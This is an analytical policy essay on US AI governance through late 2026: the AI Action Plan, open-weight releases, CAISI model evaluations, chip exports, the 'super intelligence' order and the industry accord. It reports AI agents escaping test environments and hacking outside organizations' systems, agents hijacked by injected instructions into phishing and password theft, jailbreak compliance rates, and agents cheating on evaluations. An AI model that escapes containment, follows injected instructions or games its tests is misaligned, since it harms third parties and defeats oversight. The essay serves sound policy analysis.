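The first section of the first pillar is called "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The science office was to ask businesses which federal rules hindered AI, and the budget office was to work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The AI Action Plan also ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden, to make sure that they didn't "unduly burden AI innovation". Elsewhere it called for a "try-first" culture in industries that had been slow to adopt AI.

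Some of these rules surely did more harm than good, and a requirement that delays a transmission line has nothing to do with whether a model is safe. But the AI Action Plan gives no test for telling a useless rule from a useful one. An agency has to justify keeping a rule, but it can drop one without showing that nothing depended on it.

The provision on the states matters more for AI catastrophe, because Congress had passed no law requiring developers of frontier models to manage catastrophic risks. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Under the plan, agencies would instead consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The AI Action Plan made an exception for "prudent laws" but did not define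 them.

The plan threatens to withhold "AI-related" federal funding from states with AI regulations it considers burdensome. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri thought the effect would depend on how broadly officials read "AI-related". As agencies adopt more AI, more of their grants could qualify. California still passed a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

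In December 2025, Trump issued an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some broadband money to states' AI rules. A single national standard would be easier for companies to follow than 50 different ones and could be just as strict, but Trump moved against the state laws before there was a federal law to replace them.

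The White House wanted NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to stop mentioning misinformation, diversity and climate change. This change drew more attention than it deserved. Dropping misinformation loses something, because propaganda made with AI is a form of misuse. But the framework would keep its advice on testing and accountability, and a developer worried about biological weapons would find it about as useful as before.

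### Open weights: spreading a technology and losing control of it

The White House also wanted American companies to release more open-weight models. Its commercial and scientific reasons were that startups can adapt an open model without depending on its maker, hospitals can run one without sending patient data to another company, and researchers can study the weights. Its strategic reason was that open models could become "global standards", so it matters which country they come from.

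That reason became stronger over the following year. In its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no open-weight model to match Chinese ones at the price and performance customers wanted. It also concluded that China was distributing such models to make other countries dependent on them. When a company in the United States or abroad builds on a Chinese model, its engineers learn Chinese tools and China's ecosystem grows.

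But publishing the weights also removes most of the developer's ways to prevent misuse. Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased American model substantially helps someone trying to make a pathogen. If the company keeps the weights private, it can block dangerous questions, watch for suspicious accounts, ban users, and fix weaknesses. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own computers and remove the safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that users can also share copies freely, so the company can't recall the model after discovering a problem.

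The company therefore has to remove the dangerous ability before release or withhold the weights. The White House called that choice "fundamentally up to the developer". CAISI could warn the company, but under the plan the government would still encourage open release and wouldn't set a level of danger at which it should stop.

Supporters of open release can correctly reply that a dangerous American model adds little risk if an equally capable Chinese one is already available. But an American model has to be better or cheaper than the Chinese ones to win back many customers, and a better model gives criminals capabilities they didn't have before. It also gives Chinese developers a free copy to learn from, although the Action Plan calls for keeping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation".

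How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, because defenders can use that time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how long open models took to match the hacking skills of the best closed ones. Recent open models took four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A software company can fix many flaws in four months, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, so the case for holding back weights is stronger for biology than for hacking.

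Companies can also delay a release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai launched its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, then released them to everyone. The White House had not asked American companies for even this short a delay.

Caleb Withers of CNAS thought the plan left room for a stricter policy later. He read it as arguably compatible with the position of a 2024 Commerce Department report, which praised open models but found too little evidence to rule out future restrictions. He still thought catching up with Chinese open models was the right priority in July 2025. That view was defensible at the time, though the narrowing gap on hacking has since weakened it.

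### China in international bodies

The plan treats China as a competitor for influence over international rules. Its section "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" says that the United Nations, the G7 and other organizations have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan calls for the State and Commerce Departments to argue for rules that encourage innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

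The worry about surveillance standards is reasonable. A country that adopts equipment built to a Chinese standard may find it hard to switch suppliers later, and the standard may make mass surveillance easier. But the AI Action Plan proposes no joint safety work with China, even on dangers the two governments share. It calls for working with "allies and partners" to make the screening of DNA orders international, although a Chinese supplier that doesn't screen its orders is as dangerous to Americans as a British one.

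Michael Depp of CNAS saw little change in policy beyond tone. Earlier administrations had also opposed enforceable United Nations rules on AI, and the United States had proposed vague codes of its own, including its 2023 declaration on military AI. His view is fair on the United Nations, but Biden had also sought talks with China about AI, and the plan dropped that part of the policy.

Three days after the plan came out, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai. Beijing may well have mainly wanted more influence, but the plan assigned no official to find out whether such an offer was serious. Trump's later agreements with Xi on AI incidents and military decisions went further than anything in the plan.

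### How people received it

Safety groups had expected a worse plan. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, in Transformer, reported that almost everyone its writer spoke to was pleasantly surprised, mainly by the plan's support for interpretability, CAISI, biosecurity and chip controls. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the plan "cautiously promising". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said it was well received because its authors understood that safety and innovation "aren't conflicting values".

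It probably also helped that the AI Action Plan gave safety researchers a research program in one chapter and companies fewer rules in another. The conflict between these aims is visible only where provisions overlap, as with open weights.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the research and testing provisions and the faster permits for data centers, but asked for a law requiring leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests. Anthropic noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic itself already had voluntary safety frameworks, and that it had launched Claude Opus 4 with added protections against weapons-related misuse. This shows that a company can take precautions and still compete, but not that the precautions were sufficient or that every competitor will match them. Anthropic also opposed preventing states from regulating AI if Congress did not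 act.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* compared the proposed evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The comparison overstates CAISI's power, because CAISI can't keep a model off the market as the FDA can with a drug. The group worried mainly that officials might punish states for stronger safety or civil rights rules, or use the ban on "ideological bias" in government AI to exclude companies whose ethical safeguards they disliked.

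*Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the free-market think tank R Street, was more enthusiastic and treated open models as a matter of national security. It praised the plan for building cybersecurity into every pillar and said that success would depend on "the rigor of our follow-through". CNAS's experts mostly agreed but had more reservations about the details. Morgan Peirce wanted government and industry to rehearse AI emergencies together, since sharing information wouldn't prepare them for an attack. Janet Egan recalled that a couple of accidents had set the nuclear industry back for decades, and thought that a large AI accident could similarly make the United States lose its lead.

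The harshest criticism came from outside national security circles. The AI Now Institute and dozens of labor, consumer and environmental groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and accused the White House of letting technology and oil companies write the rules. On catastrophic risk, the most pointed critic was Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute. He told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control and "at best a start". Transformer added that companies still had no duty to evaluate their models, and that nobody knew how much money the research would get.

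Kleinman's objection seems right. The AI Action Plan calls for research on controlling AI but doesn't say what might happen if developers build much more capable systems before that research succeeds. Because it omits this danger, it never has to address whether developers should wait.

### CAISI and its evaluations

CAISI did more visible work under the plan than any other body responsible for safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 by renaming and refocusing Biden's AI Safety Institute. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that it was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. Withers noted that it had been unclear whether the institute would survive the change of president.

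CAISI was renamed again after Trump's order on "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate focused on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which the center addresses through voluntary agreements with developers. The mandate also includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The focus on demonstrable risks keeps the staff from speculating, but it suits loss of control poorly, because a convincing demonstration might come too late.

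The center's published assessments of models have all been about Chinese ones, with American models as a yardstick:

| Model | Date published | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | Behind the best American models on almost every benchmark, and far easier to misuse |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | The best Chinese model at its release, and heavily censored in Chinese |
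| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | About as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, with mixed safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | July 23, 2026 | Well behind the best American models at hacking, but able to attack weak networks |

Officials quoted the first evaluation most. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two security tests. In one, the testers gave AI agents a task and exposed them to malicious instructions designed to divert them from it. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

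In the other test, the testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of the requests, and the American models with 8 percent. The hijacking result matters to any business that uses the model. The jailbreak result is less useful for judging what determined criminals could do, because they can strip the safeguards from an open model.

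Lutnick credited the plan for the evaluation and declared that "American AI dominates". He oversees CAISI, which gave it a reason to reach the conclusion he wanted, but its later results suggest that it stayed honest. In 2025 it found that one American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less on average. But in May of the following year, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

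The May evaluation also explains how CAISI measures a lag, with a method borrowed from school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results on all the benchmarks. On its ability scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which gives the American model about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI finds when American models reached the Chinese model's level.

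Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on which tests are included. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro level with American models that were only about two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones, which developers can't train on. But that estimate is an average over five fields, and the gap can vary between them. In CAISI's December 2025 figures, Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1 percent to 91.8 percent, but solved 40 percent of the tasks on a hacking test, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.

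The newer models had more dangerous skills and weak safeguards. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help write software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

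This information is useful to American defenders because Kimi K3 was about to become an open-weight model. CAISI also tests American models privately, and in 2025 it found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that the company quickly fixed. The public learns much less about those tests, so it can't use them to judge whether American developers are being careful enough.

### The other safety provisions by late 2026

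Work on incidents started slowly. NIST held a workshop to prepare guidance in May 2026, ten months after the plan, and the slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), have the subtitle "Sketching the Problem Space". By December, NIST had published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced models. These practices go beyond the plan, in which incident response mostly meant protecting services from systems already in use. They are also more relevant to loss of control, because a model that escapes its test environment does so before release.

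CAISI also published work on how to test AI models. In March 2026, NIST (2026) summarized three workshops on monitoring AI after release, where participants repeatedly asked for more guidance. The center studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations and agreed to help the government's purchasing agency test models before buying them. Late in 2026, it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Measuring uplift properly matters a great deal for biological weapons, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger.

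The research program on interpretability, control and robustness is harder to assess because DARPA had related projects before the plan. Without a budget line, it's difficult to tell new work from relabeled old work. The administration's wider science policy didn't help the program. Two months before the plan, the administration had asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, one of the program's partners, by more than half, though it wanted to spare AI. Congress refused most of the cut in January 2026.

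### Chips for China

The AI Action Plan describes denying advanced computing power to adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It recommends new controls on the components of chipmaking machines and better enforcement against smuggling. It also suggests location verification, which can work by timing a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away.

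Enforcement needed money, which the plan didn't provide. Transformer cited a Financial Times finding that smugglers had recently moved at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips into China. It also quoted a congressional aide who called the export control bureau's computer systems "a legitimate national security threat".

Meanwhile, the government was loosening its controls on chip exports. In April 2025 it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. In July, just over a week before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to allow the sales again.

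Anthropic objected on technical grounds. While a model answers a question, the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 does only about 15 percent as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, but its memory is slightly faster. No Chinese chip could match that memory, and Huawei was struggling to make enough chips of any kind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the controls it wanted, but its technical point is still correct.

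Defenders of the sales, including Sacks and Nvidia's Huang, argued that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep using Nvidia's software, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers. Anthropic replied that exports wouldn't stop Beijing from pursuing self-reliance. The plan can't settle this argument because it contains two ideas of how to win. Selling chips to China helps the United States if winning means having the largest ecosystem, but hurts it if winning means having the most computing power.

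In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is over six times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

The Commerce Department added limits in January 2026. An independent US laboratory has to test the chips first, shipments to China can't exceed half of the volume sold to American customers, and buyers have to show that they have security procedures and won't use the chips for military purposes. Officials decide each application separately, and Nvidia's newer, faster chips remain off limits. The volume cap is the most useful of these conditions because officials can check it at the border, while a promise about military use is much harder to check once the chips are inside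 a Chinese data center.

The United States also began to bargain with its export controls. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklist, which closed a large loophole. China responded by limiting exports of rare earths, and in November both governments suspended their measures for a year. None of these bargains covered AI safety, although chips were probably the best thing the United States had to offer in return for concessions on it.

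In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) listed the remaining controls among the pressures on Chinese developers, along with a crackdown on copying abilities from American models.

In mid-2026 the administration also told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its latest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argued that this conflicted with the plan's aim of getting the world to build on American AI. A foreign company that has lost access to a model has a good reason to switch to one it can download and keep, and the best of those are Chinese.

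## The White House order and company accord of September 2026

The Action Plan left AI companies to decide how to test their models and what to do with the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that during some of these tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser) escaped the environments meant to contain them. Mascellino lists four incidents in which Anthropic's models entered other organizations' systems, along with incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

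A test of hacking ability usually gives the agent a practice network to attack. If that network has an unnoticed internet connection, an agent trying hard to finish its task may attack a real network. It was now much harder for officials to treat an AI system that exceeds its limits as a thought experiment, as they could before 2026.

### Company pauses and calls to slow down

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. Axios reported in August that the company was suspending for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It has since removed live internet access from frontier training and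 built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a week or two and stay in business, but they are little evidence that it could stop for months. If the New York Times report that Basu summarized is right, the pauses also came late, because OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

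In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, according to Axios.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) described local opposition to data centers as a problem for Republicans in the November 3 midterm elections. The White House therefore had reason to be seen acting on AI, though donations from the industry gave it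 a reason not to do much. According to The Straits Times, AI executives and investors made some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million.

### The order: a new name for AI

Trump had first tried out the new name at the United Nations General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) added that the old name implied that the tools merely copy human thinking.

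Executive Order 14434 applies the new name, or "SI", to letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old name. The legal definition hasn't changed, so the new term covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

The government's use of "superintelligence" for all AI causes a problem because AI developers already use the word for systems far beyond human ability. An official who wants a special rule for those systems now has no obvious word for them. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which sounds like a ban on all AI if its title is read with the government's new meaning.

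The request for a legal definition could matter more than the name. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had to draft language for Congress and advise whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. A broad definition would change little, but a narrow one based on what a system can do could later determine which models a safety law covers. Wiley Rein expected the draft to build on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council. In it, he described American work on testing models but argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation.

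### The accord: four layers of control

The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Under the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
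2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer addresses loss of control better than most earlier official language. Biden's memorandum provided for tests of finished models before release, while the companies promised to watch for misalignment during training. This makes sense because several of the summer's incidents happened before release. The clause on hacking is plainly a response to those incidents.

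The rest resembles the way banks and listed companies check themselves, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee. That system catches much fraud and error, but it relies on things AI doesn't have yet. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with standards that the company didn't write, and directors who sign false accounts can face prosecution. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to stop 60 percent of dangerous biology questions and the filter does so, the auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended.

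None of the four layers requires a company to delay a model, publish an audit or report a problem to the government. The findings go to the board, whose directors have a legal duty to the company and its shareholders. They therefore have good reason to prevent a scandal but less reason to give up a lead over a competitor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Together, these two clauses give the six signatories an early say in any future law. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, didn't sign.

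Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the companies for policing themselves. His vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a claim that the job was done.

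OpenAI's pause was still in force when Brockman signed. The signatures are also personal, and signatories can leave their companies. Jensen Huang had left Nvidia by November 21, when AsiaOne described him as its former chief executive. But the text commits "each of our companies", so it should still bind Nvidia's new management to whatever extent it binds anyone.

### China as a reason not to slow down

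Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) cited the remark before the two men met again. A few days after the September summit, Trump went further and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported this on October 2, together with the company accord. Trump also claimed that China was driving the anger of data center opponents.

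He argues that guardrails slow American developers and that Chinese developers won't slow down with them. The first claim is at least partly true. The second is a prediction about Beijing, and the natural way to test it is to ask Beijing to cooperate and see how it responds. Refusing to slow down because China won't, while also refusing to work with China on safety, leaves no way to find out whether the prediction is right.

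There is still a respectable case for refusing. The leading country gives up more in a joint slowdown than the one behind. Chinese officials could use talks to learn how American companies test and contain their models, and nobody has yet shown how either side would catch the other cheating. These are better reasons to start with small, checkable steps than to take none.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that the American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which he said hackers were already using. His argument makes sense for that kind of misuse. But the incidents that brought the executives to the White House involved American models, and a longer lead over China would not have prevented them.

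### From Washington to Shenzhen

The talks continued, though Trump had seemed to dismiss them. During Xi's state visit in late September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session due by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official statements side by side, which match closely except that the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" throughout.

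The incident channel is modest but useful. If an American agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, it would look like an American cyberattack to Chinese security officials, and they might retaliate. A prompt call explaining that it was an accident, with technical details to help them shut the agent out, could prevent that. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, though they agreed about very little else.

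The channel has practical weaknesses. Public statements in mid-November still didn't explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of. Under the accord a company's findings go to its board, so the government might learn of an escaped agent from the press or from Beijing.

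On November 10 Bessent described a broader agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. Some of this should be easy, because if American engineers explain how they seal a test environment, Chinese models become less likely to escape without becoming much more capable. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are harder to share, since a reader can learn from good questions which steps matter.

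Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The most specific result was their agreement that humans should be involved in major military operations. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported that they agreed to set up minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026), Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures. He had rejected that kind of cooperation seven weeks earlier.

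The change is smaller than it sounds. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the same meeting Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) makes clear that Trump objected to global rules. His statements are consistent if he dislikes rules from international bodies but will accept an arrangement with one other country that he can leave when he likes. Such an arrangement might well handle accidents, but it would probably not restrain a government that thought it was about to win the competition.

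Xi gives up little by calling for human control, and China, which is behind, would benefit from US restraint. His call may still be sincere, but US officials would learn more from a Chinese offer to let outsiders test a model before release.

Neither side offered to trade anything for safety. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened those controls again, extending them to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs seem likely to take up most of the time.

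### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei's September essay argued for slowing down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law to do this. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a training run that it judged too risky. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

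The most original part is the wait before a company can use a new model for AI research. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. If a new model has a hidden fault, such as a tendency to cheat on tests it can't pass, and immediately starts writing its successor's training code, the fault can spread before anyone finds it. Two or three months would give evaluators time to look, and the company could still improve its older models during the wait. Because the wait applies to research, the company should also lose fewer customers than it would from an equally long delay in release.

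Amodei opposes a general pause, and China is an important reason. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he had argued that stopping was unrealistic because authoritarian countries would carry on. He wanted democracies to deny those countries chips and use the time gained to build AI more carefully. This is the argument that winning is a safety measure, but he also proposes a way to use the lead, which official versions usually leave out.

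Whether Amodei's plan works depends on the size of the American lead. CAISI put the best Chinese model it tested in May about eight months behind. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length and didn't slow China at all, it would use up between a quarter and three-eighths of that lead, and three or four waits would use up all of it. Both assumptions are too pessimistic. American researchers would keep working during a wait, and if Chinese developers depend on copying abilities from American models, as House investigators concluded, slower American progress would slow them too. Still, the measured lead is shorter than the margin of years Amodei hoped for in January. His plan probably needs either much stronger chip controls or a similar wait in China, and a Chinese wait would require the kind of agreement that Trump and Xi have only begun to discuss.

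A law would solve a different problem, competition between American companies. Each company may want to slow down but fear that the others won't. They can't easily agree to slow down together, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves, usually by backing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic is one of the leading companies, and according to Basu, its leaked prospectus for a stock market listing laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. A company of that size can easily afford a compliance department, but the cost would be a much greater burden for a startup trying to catch up. Evaluators who know only the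 leading companies' methods might also treat anything unfamiliar as dangerous.

But the charge does not fit some of the proposals well. The wait and the power to block training would restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Very few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a law that exempts everyone else would not affect most startups. Congress could limit the remaining danger by setting the threshold high and keeping the companies off the body that writes the tests.

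Sacks's preferred alternative, self-regulation under the accord, is even more open to the objection that incumbents will make the rules. The established companies write the safety standards in meetings with each other, choose their own auditors and may later see the results become law. The better objection to Amodei is that waiting would use up the lead over China faster than it improves safety. That objection deserves an answer with numbers, whatever Anthropic's motives are.

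### Progress by early December

Kratsios's 60-day deadline for drafting a statutory definition of AI passed on November 28. His draft would have no legal effect until Congress acted, and Congress had not changed the existing definition.

On September 29, Trump told reporters at the White House that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools and would soon name a new official to lead AI policy. He named no board members. Neither idea is in the four layers of the accord. A board that a President creates on his own has whatever powers he gives it and can't compel a company to hand over a model. It could still be useful if its members were independent and published their findings.

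The most visible progress on audits was at Anthropic and OpenAI. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

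The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But METR had already shown that an evaluator invited by a company can still criticize it bluntly. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

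This is the most useful evidence anyone could have sought under the accord's third layer, but it is also uncomfortable. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reason weakens with each new model. The accord requires only that an auditor report this to the board and that the board hear the report, so the board can comply and still decide to continue.

### A commission or a joint committee

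Congress has no body whose main job is to assess AI risks. The USCC's mandate is China, and its November 2026 report was limited to trade and technology. Proposals for a new commission go back at least to June 2023, when Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced the National AI Commission Act. The bill, which died without a vote, would have created a 20-member commission, half chosen by each party, to review how the government regulates AI and recommend a risk-based system.

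A commission on AI risk could advance safety policy as the NSCAI advanced competition policy. The NSCAI gave Congress draft laws that were ready to pass, and its most successful proposals already had supporters. A new commission would need to be equally practical. Its mandate would need to name loss of control, because the NSCAI and the USCC both wrote mostly about what Congress had asked them to study. It would also need to work faster than the NSCAI, which took more than two years, because the models under study would now go out of date several times in that period.

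A joint committee of the House and Senate would be stronger, since its members can write laws as well as recommend them. Congress tried this with another dangerous technology in 1946, when it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about secrets. A committee on AI with the same right could ask CAISI for its mostly unpublished findings on American models, and ask the intelligence agencies what they know about China's projects. It could then consider both dangers together.

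The atomic committee is a warning as well as a model. Its members became some of the strongest supporters of nuclear power in Washington, and critics complained that they promoted the industry they were supposed to oversee. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. Members of an AI committee would get regular secret briefings on Chinese progress, which would make it hard for them to vote for anything that slowed American companies.

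A bill from Sanders and Casar would go much further. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's waiting period also covers this process, so a committee seeking a compromise could start there.

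## How close China is and what it is racing for

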